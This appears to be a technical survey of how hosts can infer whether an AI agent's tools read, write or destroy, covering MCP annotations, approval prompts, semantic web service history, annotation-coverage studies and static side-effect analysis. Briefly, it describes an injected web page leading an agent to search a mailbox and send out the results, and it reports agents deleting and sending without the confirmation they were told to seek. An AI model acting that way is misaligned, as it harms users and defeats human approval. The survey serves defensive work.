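# Inferring what an AI agent's tools can do from their code, API specifications and documentation

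## Agent tools, consequence classes and the evidence for inferring them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output. The model produces only text. To search a mailbox or issue a refund, it writes a request that names a function and supplies arguments, and the program around the model runs the function and passes the result back. A function that an agent can call this way is a *tool*. Some tools only look things up. Others change records that a person could change back, and a few do things that nobody can undo, such as paying a bill or writing to a customer. So the program must decide whether to run each call unattended or hold it until a person approves.

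A label on each tool can settle most of these decisions in advance. The tool's author is usually best placed to supply it, but authors omit labels and sometimes get them wrong. Someone else can then try to infer the label from the tool's code, recordings of its use, or its specifications and documentation.

### What the model and the host each see

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for offering tools to agents. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software libraries, a fourfold increase within the year. The specification released on 28 July 2026 is the fifth. In November, MCP's lead maintainers, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), announced a schedule of two releases a year in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, so the details of the fields below may well change.

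A Model Context Protocol (MCP) *server* is a program that offers tools. It can be a process on the user's own machine or a remote service. The *host* is the application the user works in. It runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls, and it may ask the user before forwarding them. Inside the host, a separate component called a *client* maintains the connection to each server. In the MCP project's example, the code editor Visual Studio Code is the host, and it creates one client for a server from the company Sentry and another for a server for local files. MCP documents often say "client" when describing decisions that the host makes.

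The host sends a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with a definition of each tool. According to the Model Context Protocol specification's page *Tools* (2026), a definition contains a name, a description, an input schema and optional fields, including a display title, an output schema and *annotations* in which an author can declare how the tool behaves. The page's example is `get_weather`, which has the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one required input, a string called `location`. When the model picks this tool, the host sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the argument "New York", and the server runs its function and returns the result as text for the model to read.

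None of these fields contains the tool's code. A host has to get the code some other way, which may be easy when the server runs on the user's machine and impossible when it runs on somebody else's. The model often gets even less information than the host. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small open models to call tools, and in their standard set-up the model received the name, description and parameters. With their first trained models, they found that annotations often never reached the model.

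### Why the host needs a label before the call

Approval is useful only before a tool call takes effect, for example before a server sends an email, so the host has to judge the call from information available beforehand. The Model Context Protocol project's description of the architecture assigns this job to the host, which enforces security policies and consent requirements and handles the user's authorization decisions. A server is poorly placed to do it because the full conversation stays with the host by design, and without access to the user's request, a server cannot determine whether the user wanted an action such as a refund.

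Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a person should be able to deny any tool call. The specification's page on tools recommends that clients prompt for confirmation on "sensitive operations" and show the user the inputs before the call, but it doesn't specify which operations are sensitive. Asking about every call would satisfy the recommendation but take up the user's time and attention. Asking more selectively requires a *consequence class* for each tool, which is a category for the worst effect that the tool's calls can have. The host uses this class to decide whether a call needs approval.

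Instructing the model to confirm before irreversible actions may not be enough. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this in EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop where an agent handles mail, calendars and orders. Despite the instruction, the base model, before any extra training, made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation on the main test set. They tested small models, and larger ones may well do better. But they also cite ClawsBench, a test of productivity agents on mock mail, calendar and document services, which found unsafe actions in 7 to 33% of runs even with full supporting software around the model. A host that checks a label before forwarding the call does not rely on the model following its instructions.

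Some toolkits already work this way. Databricks' *Interface*, a reference page for tool annotations in the company's AppKit toolkit, documents an `effect` label that triggers the approval gate when its value is write, update or destructive. The page deprecates two older true-or-false flags, `readOnly` and `destructive`, in favour of this label.

### The four hints in MCP

MCP itself still uses true-or-false flags. The specification revision of 26 March 2025 added its annotations, which consist of four flags and a display title. The wording and defaults in the table come from *mcp_types*, the type reference for MCP's Python library, and the last column comes from the MCP project's post on what annotations are for.

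| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a host may do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates (when false, it makes only additive ones) | true | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | Retry safely after a failure |
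| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open set of external entities, as a web search does | true | Scrutinise the output for untrusted content |

The second and third hints apply only when `readOnlyHint` is false. Together, the first two hints therefore distinguish three grades of tool: those that change nothing, those that only add, and those that may destroy. The fourth hint instead concerns what a tool can reach and what its output may bring back, and it matters as much after the call as before.

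A host that follows the pessimistic defaults treats a tool without annotations as one that modifies its environment, possibly destructively, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and interacts with the outside world. All four annotations are hints because the protocol does not ensure that they are true, and many servers ship without them.

### Pure, read, write and destructive

EffectWorld's scale is finer and suits the approval decision better. It gives every tool one of four effects, and Kovalenko and Redchych attach a rule of conduct to each effect.

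| Class | What a call does | Examples | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it when the value is already known |
| Read | Looks at state without changing it | Find events, list emails | Do not repeat it without a write in between |
| Write | Changes state in a way that someone can correct later | Create or move an event, add to a cart | Read the state first |
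| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back: it removes data, reaches other people or moves money | Delete an event, send an email, place an order | Propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

The most important boundary for approval is between the write and destructive classes, which Kovalenko and Redchych draw "by consequence, not by mechanism". Their example is sending an email. This only adds a message to the mailbox, without deleting or overwriting anything, but it is destructive because no later call can undo the recipients having read the message.

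MCP's `destructiveHint` draws a slightly different line. It separates destructive updates from additive ones, based on how the update changes the data. An author who thinks about the mailbox can in good faith set the hint to false for an email tool, because sending an email adds a message to the mailbox. Conversely, a strict reader of the MCP definition might call moving a calendar event destructive because it overwrites the old time, while EffectWorld treats it as an ordinary write because the user can move the event back. Some disagreements between MCP annotations and EffectWorld classes are therefore only about the meaning of "destructive".

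Defining the class by consequence is awkward because whether anyone can undo a change depends on the service as well as the operation. One system deletes a file permanently, while another keeps it in a recycle bin for a month. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote the tools in EffectWorld and declared their effects, so it is clear which changes can be undone there. For a real-world tool, someone has to investigate whether the service allows a change to be undone.

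An operation is *idempotent* if calling it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as calling it once. EffectWorld, like MCP, records this in a separate flag. Cancelling an order is both idempotent and destructive. Adding an item to a cart is not idempotent, because a second call adds a second item, and it is not destructive, because the user can remove the item.

### One class for all of a tool's calls

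A label applies to a tool as a whole, but a tool can do different things on different calls. Google's `execute_sql`, which runs database statements, is an extreme case. The examples in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* include creating a dataset, deleting a customer's rows and dropping a table. A call that only selects rows changes nothing, but the host assigns the label before the model writes the statement, so the label has to cover dropping a table.

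The class of a tool is therefore the worst case over its possible calls. With the four classes in the order pure < read < write < destructive, the definition is

$$\text{class}(t) = \max_{a,\,s}\ \text{effect}(t, a, s)$$

where *t* is the tool, *a* ranges over the arguments that its input schema admits, and *s* over the states that the tool and the services behind it may be in. The states matter because the same arguments can have different effects on different days. A tool that closes an account may do nothing to an empty one and pay out the balance of another. The effect includes whatever other services do as a result of the call, whether or not the tool's author had it in mind.

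A single rare branch can therefore decide the label for a tool that is harmless nearly all the time. A host could reduce this effect by inspecting the arguments of each call, and the tool's author could split it into one tool for queries and another for changes. Each group of similar calls, and each half of a split tool, would still be labeled by its worst case.

The class also covers only one tool at a time, so it misses risks that come from combining tools. The Model Context Protocol project's post illustrates this with a tool called `search_emails`. This tool is correctly classed as a read on the EffectWorld scale, but if the agent can also read untrusted web pages and send data out, an attacker who controls one of those pages may get the agent to search the mailbox and send out the results.

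### Five kinds of evidence, and an example

Five kinds of evidence can help infer a tool's class. *Code* is the program that runs when the host calls the tool, and it shows the operations the tool itself can perform. A *recorded execution* is a log of what the tool did in one run, such as the files it wrote and the machines it contacted. An *API specification* is a machine-readable list of the requests a web service accepts, commonly in the OpenAPI format, where each operation is one HTTP method on one path. *Documentation* is the prose that a service's developers write to explain it to programmers who use it. The *description* is the short text written for the model in the tool's definition, and the host receives it automatically.

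The following example is constructed, and later sections return to it. A company gives its support agent a tool called `resolve_ticket`, with the description "Mark a support ticket as resolved". The tool takes a ticket number and a note. This is the Python code behind it, with imports and settings left out:

```python
@mcp.tool(description="Mark a support ticket as resolved",
          annotations=ToolAnnotations(read_only_hint=False, destructive_hint=False))
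def resolve_ticket(ticket_id: str, note: str) -> str:
    record(f"resolved {ticket_id}")
    reply = requests.post(f"{HELPDESK}/tickets/{ticket_id}/resolve",
                          json={"note": note})
    reply.raise_for_status()
    return f"Ticket {ticket_id} is resolved"
```

def record(line: str) -> None:
    with open("agent.log", "a") as log:
        log.write(line + "\n")
```

The handler does two things before it returns. Through the helper function `record` it appends a line to a log file on the local disk, and it sends the note in a POST request to a helpdesk service that another company runs. `HELPDESK` holds the address of that service. The service's OpenAPI specification has this entry for the request:

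```yaml
/tickets/{ticket_id}/resolve:
  post:
    operationId: resolveTicket
    summary: Resolve a ticket
    parameters:
      - name: ticket_id
        in: path
        required: true
        schema: {type: string}
    requestBody:
      required: true
      content:
        application/json:
          schema:
            type: object
            properties:
              note: {type: string}
    responses:
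      "200":
        description: Ticket resolved
```

When the helpdesk service receives the request, it marks the ticket as resolved and then emails the note to the customer. The email appears nowhere in the Python code or the OpenAPI entry. A program on the other company's machines sends it, and the tool's author may never have seen that program.

The true class of `resolve_ticket` is destructive, because a tool takes the class of its most severe effect. The log line is a write, and so is the change to the ticket, which a support worker can reopen. The email is destructive because it reaches another person and nobody can recall it. The author's annotations, neither read-only nor destructive, correspond most closely to write, which is the tool's *declared label*. That label is too mild, an error called *under-labelling*. The opposite error, *over-labelling*, is declaring a class more severe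 than the effects warrant. The author could easily have made this mistake honestly by thinking of the ticket and not of the customer.

A host that trusts this declaration and asks the user to approve only destructive tools would run every call without asking. Even if a host did ask, and showed the inputs as the specification recommends, the user would see only a ticket number, a note and a description that does not mention email. An *inferred label* is one that somebody other than the tool's author derives from evidence. It would correct the declaration only if that evidence showed that the tool emails the customer.

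## Effects that authors declare, from semantic web services to MCP annotations

Nobody would have to infer a tool's consequence class if its author provided a complete, machine-readable statement of what each call does. Twenty years before MCP, researchers tried to get web service authors to provide such statements. A company could describe its web service in WSDL (Web Services Description Language), an XML format that lists a service's operations and the messages each one accepts and returns. A program could learn from a WSDL file how to form a request, but not what the request would do. *Bringing Semantics to Web Services*, an early paper that argued for adding this information, gives the example of Amazon's WSDL operations. Their inputs and outputs all had the type "string", and programmers needed tutorials and sample code to use them properly.

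### Effects as logical formulas in OWL-S

In *OWL-S*, Martin, Burstein and colleagues (2004) proposed describing each service by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. Inputs and outputs are the information the service receives and returns. Preconditions are what must be true in the world before the call, and effects are what the call makes true in the world. In one of their examples, a shop's service takes a card number and an expiry date as inputs, requires a valid credit card as a precondition, returns a receipt as output, and has the effect of charging the card. An MCP output schema would describe the receipt but not the charge.

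An OWL-S effect is a logical formula. The one below is constructed for `resolve_ticket`, the helpdesk tool from the previous section. It uses KIF (Knowledge Interchange Format), one of several logic notations that OWL-S accepts:

```xml
<process:AtomicProcess rdf:ID="ResolveTicket">
  <process:hasResult>
    <process:Result>
      <process:hasEffect>
        <expr:KIF-Expression>
          <expr:expressionBody>
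            (and (!desk:status ?ticket !desk:resolved)
                 (!mail:received (!desk:customer_of ?ticket) ?note))
          </expr:expressionBody>
        </expr:KIF-Expression>
      </process:hasEffect>
    </process:Result>
  </process:hasResult>
</process:AtomicProcess>
```

The variables `?ticket` and `?note` stand for the tool's two inputs. The formula means that the ticket now has the status "resolved" and the ticket's customer has received the note by email. The description can therefore include the hidden email if its writer knows about it. The helpdesk company would know, but the tool's author probably wouldn't. OWL-S effects can also be conditional, so an author could state that closing an account pays out the balance only if there is one, which a true-or-false hint can't express.

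Even so, a host couldn't determine a consequence class from the formula alone. It would also need a rule for which effects are reversible, and it would need to know the vocabularies behind `desk:` and `mail:`, which somebody would have to write first.

OWL-S was meant to let software agents find, call and combine services automatically, and Martin and colleagues did not list asking a person for approval among its tasks. When an agent looks for a service, the effects that matter are the ones the customer wants, so a provider has little reason to list the others. Providers may also choose not to declare everything a service does. A bookseller, for example, can advertise buying but not browsing. A description can also be wrong and still be valid OWL-S. In the most extreme case Martin and colleagues imagine, a service advertises itself as a travel agent and then asks the caller for book titles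 and ISBNs.

### WSMO, SAWSDL and the safe attribute

A year later, de Bruijn, Bussler and colleagues (2005) submitted a rival model, *Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO)*, to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). An *ontology* is a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. WSMO divides the description of a service more finely than OWL-S does. *Interface Capability* (2007), a documentation page for the WSMO Java library wsmo4j, lists preconditions, assumptions, postconditions and effects as parts of a service's capability. Preconditions and postconditions concern information, while assumptions and effects concern the state of the world. For `resolve_ticket`, a well-formed ticket number would be a precondition and the existence of a customer with a working address an assumption. The returned sentence would be a postcondition and the email an effect. The W3C submission also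 has elements for users' goals and for mediators, which resolve mismatches between descriptions.

Other researchers preferred to extend the WSDL files that companies already had. *Web Service Semantics* (Akkiraju, Farrell and colleagues, 2005), a submission to W3C, describes WSDL-S, which lets an author attach preconditions and effects to an operation and write the underlying concepts in any ontology language. WSDL-S became the basis of SAWSDL (Semantic Annotations for WSDL), which W3C adopted as a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard, in August 2007. Cover Pages (2007), an online reference on markup languages, describes SAWSDL as a set of extension attributes that add semantic annotations to parts of a WSDL file, such as messages and operations. SAWSDL kept the general pointer from an operation to a concept but dropped the separate fields for preconditions and effects.

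WSDL 2.0 offered a much smaller declaration, `wsdlx:safe="true"`, which an author could add to an operation. W3C's *Web Services Description Language (WSDL) Version 2.0 Part 2* (2007) defines it as an assertion that the operation is safe for users to invoke, and a draft of the W3C primer explains that a safe operation does not obligate the client in any way. By this definition, a lookup that also writes a log line is safe, even though it changes something, because the change does not obligate the caller.

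The value "false" means that nobody has made any assertion about whether the operation is safe, not that the operation is unsafe. A missing attribute also counts as false. An author who knew that an operation emailed customers therefore couldn't use this attribute to warn anyone, because the operation looked the same as one that nobody had examined.

### Automatic annotation and weak adoption

Two projects published in 2004 tried to save authors some of this work. METEOR-S, at the University of Georgia, compared the data types in a WSDL file with the concepts in existing ontologies and proposed matches. ASSAM, by Heß, Johnston and Kushmerick, learned from services that people had already annotated and suggested labels for new ones. In both, a person accepted or corrected the suggestions. But both mainly labelled the subject of a service and the meaning of its data, such as that a string holds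 a postal code, and neither produced effect formulas. High accuracy at matching data types would not have shown that a program could recover what an operation does to the world, which approval decisions depend on.

So authors still had to write the effects by hand, and some people objected to the whole approach partly because of the effort. Supporters of WSDL-S complained that OWL-S and WSMO's language, WSML, required authors to build a new semantic model on top of the WSDL description they already had, and assumed that everyone used OWL, the ontology language on which OWL-S builds.

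The researchers disagreed about notation as well. The WSML submission to W3C criticises OWL-S for serious conceptual limitations and unclear formal properties, citing as an example the choice OWL-S offers between languages for preconditions and effects. Martin and colleagues had already conceded that so much choice is usually a bad idea, but argued that the differences were mostly superficial and that translating between the notations was fairly easy. That may be true of the logic, but if two providers' ontologies use different concepts for a payment, a program that reads effects from both still needs a mapping between those concepts.

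Few programs used the declarations, so authors had little to gain from making them. Marsh (2007) reported to W3C's Technical Architecture Group on how `wsdlx:safe` had fared in tests of WSDL 2.0. All three programs that parsed the test files handled the attribute in the same way, and two others exchanged messages correctly based on it. Its only built-in use was to set the default HTTP method, which was GET for a safe operation and POST for any other. Marsh also reported that WSDL 2.0 had few implementations and that he could not point to a programming model with innovative, usable support for safety.

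OWL-S and WSMO never became W3C standards. W3C published both as submissions, which carry no endorsement, and Cover Pages reported that W3C had allocated no resources to the issues raised in WSMO. Only SAWSDL's pointers and WSDL's single attribute reached Recommendation status, and neither gives an author a dedicated way to state an effect.

### The dispute over MCP's hints

MCP's annotations resemble `wsdlx:safe` far more than OWL-S. An author can fill them in within a minute, without an ontology. The argument about them was over trust. According to the Model Context Protocol project's post, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers agreed during the review of the original proposal that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore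 every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title.

As a compromise, the MCP specification calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client then sets how much weight to give them, based on the information it has about the server.

This leaves Spahr-Summers's question open for a server that the client knows nothing about, and the defaults make it harder to answer. A host that follows them already treats a tool without annotations as possibly destructive, so setting `destructiveHint` to true gives it no new information. Only hints that make a tool look milder than the default can change such a host's decision, and a dishonest author would fake those. The hints are most useful where there is another reason to trust the server, as in a company that runs its own. Even there, they are reliable only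 if the author understood the tool's effects, which was not the case for `resolve_ticket`.

The Model Context Protocol project accepts much of this in its post. It recommends that clients use untrusted hints to inform the user and rely on deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and network restrictions, for guarantees. It also suggests that a policy engine could combine hints with other signals, so the hints would not need to be perfectly reliable.

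### Proposals for new annotations

In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open. Two had draft status. One, which GitHub and OpenAI wrote together after running MCP in production, covered trust and sensitivity, and the other was a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The remaining three each proposed a single hint: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. The Model Context Protocol project suggested some tests for such proposals. The first is whether a client would behave differently because of the annotation. `wsdlx:safe` would have had difficulty passing that test. Another is whether the proposal depends on the annotation being true. If it does, the project argues, it needs a contract that the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime enforces, rather than a hint.

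A Model Context Protocol interest group now considers the proposals together, though it can only recommend changes. Its charter, dated 20 April 2026, lists four draft proposals for discussion. Two are the earlier drafts, and the others concern model preferences for tools and *tool resolution*, meaning checks before a call. The list doesn't include the three single hints, but the charter does not claim that the list is complete.

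One of the charter's open questions is whether MCP should have annotations that change between invocations. This would matter for tools such as `execute_sql`, whose effects differ widely from call to call.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) identifies reversibility as a gap. In its example, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time, notices the overspend and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the money is gone, even though both bookings worked as intended. The four hints don't let the author of a booking tool declare that a booking can be cancelled or what cancelling it achieves. An approver needs this information to tell a correctable write from an irreversible one.

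### How many tools carry annotations

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, measured servers as their authors published them. Other studies often pick popular servers or repair broken ones until they run, which biases their results. Afsar took a census of the 24,135 servers in the official public MCP registry on 22 August 2026. He then drew 400 at random from the 7,258 active servers that run on the user's own machine and are distributed as npm packages (the usual format for JavaScript software). He launched each one once, without credentials or repairs, and requested its list of tools.

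Only 195 servers completed the opening exchange. Another 150 failed, 53 needed credentials and two packages were unavailable. The working servers listed 2,766 tools, and 1,626 of them (58.8%) had no annotations. Using the same instrument, Afsar had earlier found that 41.5% of tools lacked annotations in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers. He attributes the difference to the reference servers, which tend to have annotations and make up much of such sets.

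Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. Afsar does not rule out servers that annotate only some of their tools, since his sample is compatible with a share of up to about 1.5% and an earlier run found four. The pattern suggests that authors decide once per server whether to use annotations. A missing annotation therefore probably means that the author did not use the feature at all, and gives the host no information about that particular tool.

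It also means that the 2,766 tools are not independent observations. One server in the sample advertised 300 tools, so a different decision by its author could have moved the rate by almost eleven percentage points. The share of servers without annotations is steadier, at 63%, with a range of roughly 56% to 70% after allowing for ordinary sampling error.

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, found far fewer annotations, with only 325 of 1,856 tools using them. The tools came from 100 projects, which they chose by searching GitHub for MCP servers, ranking the results by stars and screening them by hand.

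Trofimov and Novikov studied remote servers, which a client reaches over the internet without installing anything. They requested tool lists from all 9,234 remote addresses in a snapshot of the registry taken on 27 July 2026, without calling any of the tools. The 4,838 servers that answered listed 98,291 tools, of which 26.0% had no annotations. This is much better than Afsar's figure, partly because one publisher supplied 1,274 of the servers and 45% of the tools, and filled in all four hints for every tool. Without that publisher, 47.2% of the tools had no annotations.

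| Study | Servers | Tools | Without annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afsar, random draw | 195 local npm servers that started | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Afsar, curated set | 16 reference and popular servers that started | 200 | 41.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | 100 GitHub projects with many stars | 1,856 | 82.5% |
| Trofimov and Novikov | 4,838 remote servers that answered | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 3,564 | 54,064 | 47.2% |

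The samples differ in where the servers run, how the researchers chose them and how much a few large publishers affect the results. The low figure from Shi and colleagues is the hardest to explain, because they sampled popular projects, which might be expected to be better maintained. Their search for vulnerabilities dates from February 2026, so they may have collected the tools about half a year before the registry studies. Selecting by stars may also favour servers that are older than the annotations, because stars accumulate over time. Neither explanation has been tested. A fair starting assumption is that an unfamiliar server from the registry has an even chance of having no annotations.

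In the census, 65.8% of tools set `destructiveHint`, but the hint has no meaning on a read-only tool. Only 12.9% of tools set it where it applies, and 3.1% declare a destructive operation. Excluding the dominant publisher hardly changes these two shares.

Tools that destroy things or send them out seem to be more common than that. For *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of servers from the registry. In the 40 repositories whose tools they listed in full, 319 of 1,519 tools were destructive. They counted running arbitrary commands as destructive and examined repositories rather than remote services, so the two shares are not strictly comparable. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive annotation nor a confirmation step on the server, with a wide margin of 43 to 88%.

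Few programs use MCP annotations, which is the same shortage of consumers that Marsh described in 2007. Yao and colleagues traced how 41 open-source hosts and agent toolkits handle an ordinary MCP call by default and found that 32 have no approval step. Visual Studio Code skips its prompt for read-only tools. Only OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent for the command line, bases its whole decision on annotations. It prompts unless the author has marked a tool as non-destructive and either read-only or closed to the outside world. It would prompt before running `resolve_ticket` because the author left `openWorldHint` unset. If the author had considered the helpdesk a closed system and set that hint to false, Codex CLI would have let the tool send the email without prompting.

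Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if every host asked the user for approval unless an annotation marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive. They paired destructive tools from their sample with 25 applications. The share of pairs with no enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would also have to answer more prompts about harmless tools. Among tools that a simple filter had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

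## Side-effect and purity analysis of tool code

When a tool has no annotations, or the host has no reason to trust them, the tool's code may still be available. Since the 1970s, compiler writers have studied what code can change. Before a compiler can run the passes of a loop in parallel, it must establish that no procedure in the loop overwrites a variable that another pass uses. In *Retrospective*, Cooper and Kennedy (2003) look back on their work on this problem and write that the need for this analysis grew as parallel hardware arrived and programmers divided programs into more procedures.

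This work produced *static analyses*, which examine a program without running it. They were built to track changes to memory but can be extended to track a tool's effects on files, networks and databases.

### Computing what a procedure may change

The following constructed tool moves everything in a folder, including its subfolders, into an archive:

```python
def archive_folder(folder):
    for name in os.listdir(folder):
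        archive_item(os.path.join(folder, name))

def archive_item(path):
    if os.path.isdir(path):
        archive_folder(path)
    else:
        shutil.move(path, "/archive")
```

The analysis begins with a *call graph*, which has a node for every procedure and an arrow from each procedure to every procedure it may call. Here the two functions call each other, and both call Python's standard library.

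Next, the analysis collects each procedure's *direct effects*, which exclude the effects of other functions the procedure calls. If the analysis treats library calls as basic operations, it records that `archive_folder` reads a directory and that `archive_item` reads a file's type and moves a file.

It then adds the effects of each procedure's callees to the procedure's own:

$$\text{Eff}(p) = \text{Direct}(p) \cup \bigcup_{q\, \in\, \text{callees}(p)} \text{Eff}(q)$$

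A function's effect often depends on a parameter, which the analysis has to replace with whatever the caller passed in. For example, `archive_item` moves the file at `path`. `archive_folder` calls it with a path made from `folder` and a name, so the effect of that call is to move a file inside `folder`.

The equation is circular for these two functions, because each set of effects depends on the other. The analysis therefore starts from the direct effects and applies the equation repeatedly until nothing changes:

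| Round | Effects of `archive_folder` | Effects of `archive_item` |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read | Read, move |
| 1 | Read, move | Read, move |
| 2 | No change | No change |

This always ends if there are finitely many possible effects, because the sets can only grow. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Interprocedural Analysis* describes a shortcut for effects on global variables that collapses each cycle in the call graph into a single node. All the procedures in a cycle can reach one another, so they share one set of effects.

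Cooper and Kennedy trace much of this approach to Banning's *An Efficient Way to Find Side Effects of Procedure Calls and Aliases of Variables* (1979). Banning distinguished *flow-insensitive* questions, such as whether a procedure can ever change a variable, from *flow-sensitive* ones, whose answers depend on the order of the statements. He also separated the search for effects from the search for *aliases*, which are different names for the same piece of memory.

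Speed was still a problem, because an earlier method by Barth took time proportional to *N*³ + *V*³ for a program with *N* procedures and *V* variables. In 1988, Cooper and Kennedy showed that the flow-insensitive problem, ignoring aliases, can be solved by following arrows in two graphs. A procedure may change a global variable if its arrows in the call graph lead to a procedure that changes the variable directly. The second graph is for parameters that a procedure can modify, and has an arrow wherever one procedure passes its own parameter as a parameter of another. Each search takes time proportional to at most (*N* + *E*)*V*, where *E* is the number of call sites in the program.

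This matters for tools because a short handler can depend on very large libraries. Suppose a server and its libraries contain 10,000 procedures and 50,000 calls, and the analysis tracks ten kinds of effect instead of variables. The newer bound gives 600,000 steps, while the cubic one gives about a trillion.

A consequence class describes the worst case over all possible calls, so flow-insensitive analysis gives a host most of what it needs. But it gives the same result for a tool that deletes a record immediately and one that first saves a copy the user can restore. Telling them apart requires flow-sensitive analysis, and Cooper and Kennedy note that Myers proved flow-sensitive problems intractable in their most general form.

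### Rival definitions of purity

A procedure with no side effects is *pure*. In *Type, Ability, and Effect Systems*, Bao and Rompf (2025) compare type systems that track effects and find no universally accepted definition of purity. In one definition they propose, a pure term finishes, always gives the same result and has no effects. They don't count a change to internal state as an effect if it can't influence the result of anything else.

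Pearce (2010), in *Modular Purity Analysis for Java*, calls a function pure if it has no observable side effects. The function must not modify any state that existed before the call or perform any input or output, such as reading or writing files. This definition excludes a function that stores its last answer to save time, even if no caller could notice.

*Checking Observational Purity of Procedures* (Arora, Komondoor and Ramalingam, 2019) uses a definition of purity that allows a procedure to write to global variables. Its example computes factorials and keeps the most recent result in a global variable. The procedure is *observationally pure* because the same argument always produces the same answer, regardless of earlier calls. Proving this is harder than looking for writes to memory. The paper's method needs an *invariant*, a statement about the stored values that holds before and after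 every call, and a theorem prover to check it.

Sălcianu and Rinard's *Purity and Side Effect Analysis for Java Programs* (2005) treats a method as pure if it doesn't change any memory location that existed before the call, so a pure method may create new objects and change them.

The definition of purity used to label tools determines which mistakes are possible. An agent can skip a call to a tool in EffectWorld's pure class if it already has the value. Under Sălcianu and Rinard's definition, a function that returns the current time is pure because it changes nothing in memory, but an agent that reused yesterday's answer would be wrong. Their definition also omits effects outside the program. Taken literally, it means that a method that sends an email would be pure if it altered no existing object.

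### Letting a method change the objects it creates

Older purity checkers rejected any method that wrote to the *heap*, the memory where a program keeps its objects, which excluded much harmless code. Sălcianu and Rinard's example is `sumX`, a Java method that adds up the x coordinates of a list of points. It goes through the list with an iterator, an object that records the current position and changes at each step. An older checker would reject `sumX` as impure, even though the iterator didn't exist before the call and the list doesn't change.

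Sălcianu and Rinard combined two techniques to recognise such cases. *Pointer analysis* computes which objects each variable may refer to, and *escape analysis* computes which objects other code may reach. Their analysis builds a graph of the objects a method uses and distinguishes those the method created from those it received as parameters or loaded from outside. All objects created by the same line of code share one node, which keeps the graph finite even when a loop creates millions of them.

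The analysis also records every field that the method may change, except for fields of newly created objects. At each call, it matches the callee's parameters to objects in the caller. It then records the callee's changes for the caller only if they affect objects that existed before the caller started. For `sumX`, the list of changes is empty. A method in the same program that swaps the coordinates of every point is impure. The analysis reports that this method may change the x and y fields of the points, but not the links between the list's cells.

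The evaluation covered ten small Java applications with between 203 and 308 methods each, including library methods. The analysis found 53 to 63% of the methods in each application to be pure. Among methods written by the applications' own programmers, the share ranged from 31% to 89%. No analysis took longer than about seven seconds. These percentages show how many methods the analysis could prove pure, not how accurate it was, and some of the remaining methods may also be pure.

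In a second test, Sălcianu and Rinard verified that methods for checking whether a data structure is intact were pure for eight data structures. To do this, they had to give up some *soundness*, the guarantee that an analysis misses no effect of the kind it covers. The checking methods call others, such as `equals` and `hashCode`, whose code depends on what the data structure contains, so the researchers told the analysis to assume that these were pure. Some weren't, because several Java library classes store values such as hash codes for later use. Sălcianu and Rinard checked the reported changes by hand and confirmed that they affected only stored values of this kind.

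They considered this a good tradeoff, and it probably is for finding bugs or documenting code. For labels, the analysis is useful because it reported what had changed, so a person could decide whether the change mattered.

### A table from library calls to effects

Compilers are concerned with memory, whereas consequence classes depend on files, networks, processes and databases. No amount of pointer analysis will find in a program's memory that `os.remove` deletes a file. Someone has to supply that fact, usually in a table that lists library calls and their effects. (For Android, researchers could derive much of this table from the platform's own permission checks.) A table for Python tools might contain entries like these:

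| Library call | Effect | Possible classes |
|---|---|---|
| `open(path)` | Reads a file | Read |
| `open(path, "a")` | Appends to a file | Write |
| `os.remove(path)` | Deletes a file | Destructive |
| `requests.post(url)` | Sends data to another machine | Read to destructive |
| `cursor.execute(sql)` | Runs a database statement | Read to destructive |
| `subprocess.run(command)` | Runs another program | Pure to destructive |

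With such a table, the equation for Eff(*p*) needs no change. The analysis looks up each library call, treats the entry as a direct effect, and passes it up the call graph to the tool.

Whoever writes the table also has to choose where the analysis stops. If the table covers only Python's standard library, the analysis has to follow a call to the third-party library `requests` through that library and the packages beneath it, down to the function that writes bytes to a network connection. This gives it more chances to lose track of the call, and at that level a request that fetches a page looks much like one that cancels an order. An entry for `requests.post` keeps the HTTP method visible, but someone has to write and maintain entries for every popular library.

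#### Capslock

Google's tool Capslock applies this method to programs written in Go. *Capslock* (2023) announced an early version that reports paths through the code to privileged operations in Go's standard library. It was meant to help programmers judge the packages they depend on. A *capability*, such as network access, is something the code can do whether or not it has flaws, so it differs from a known vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone has already found.

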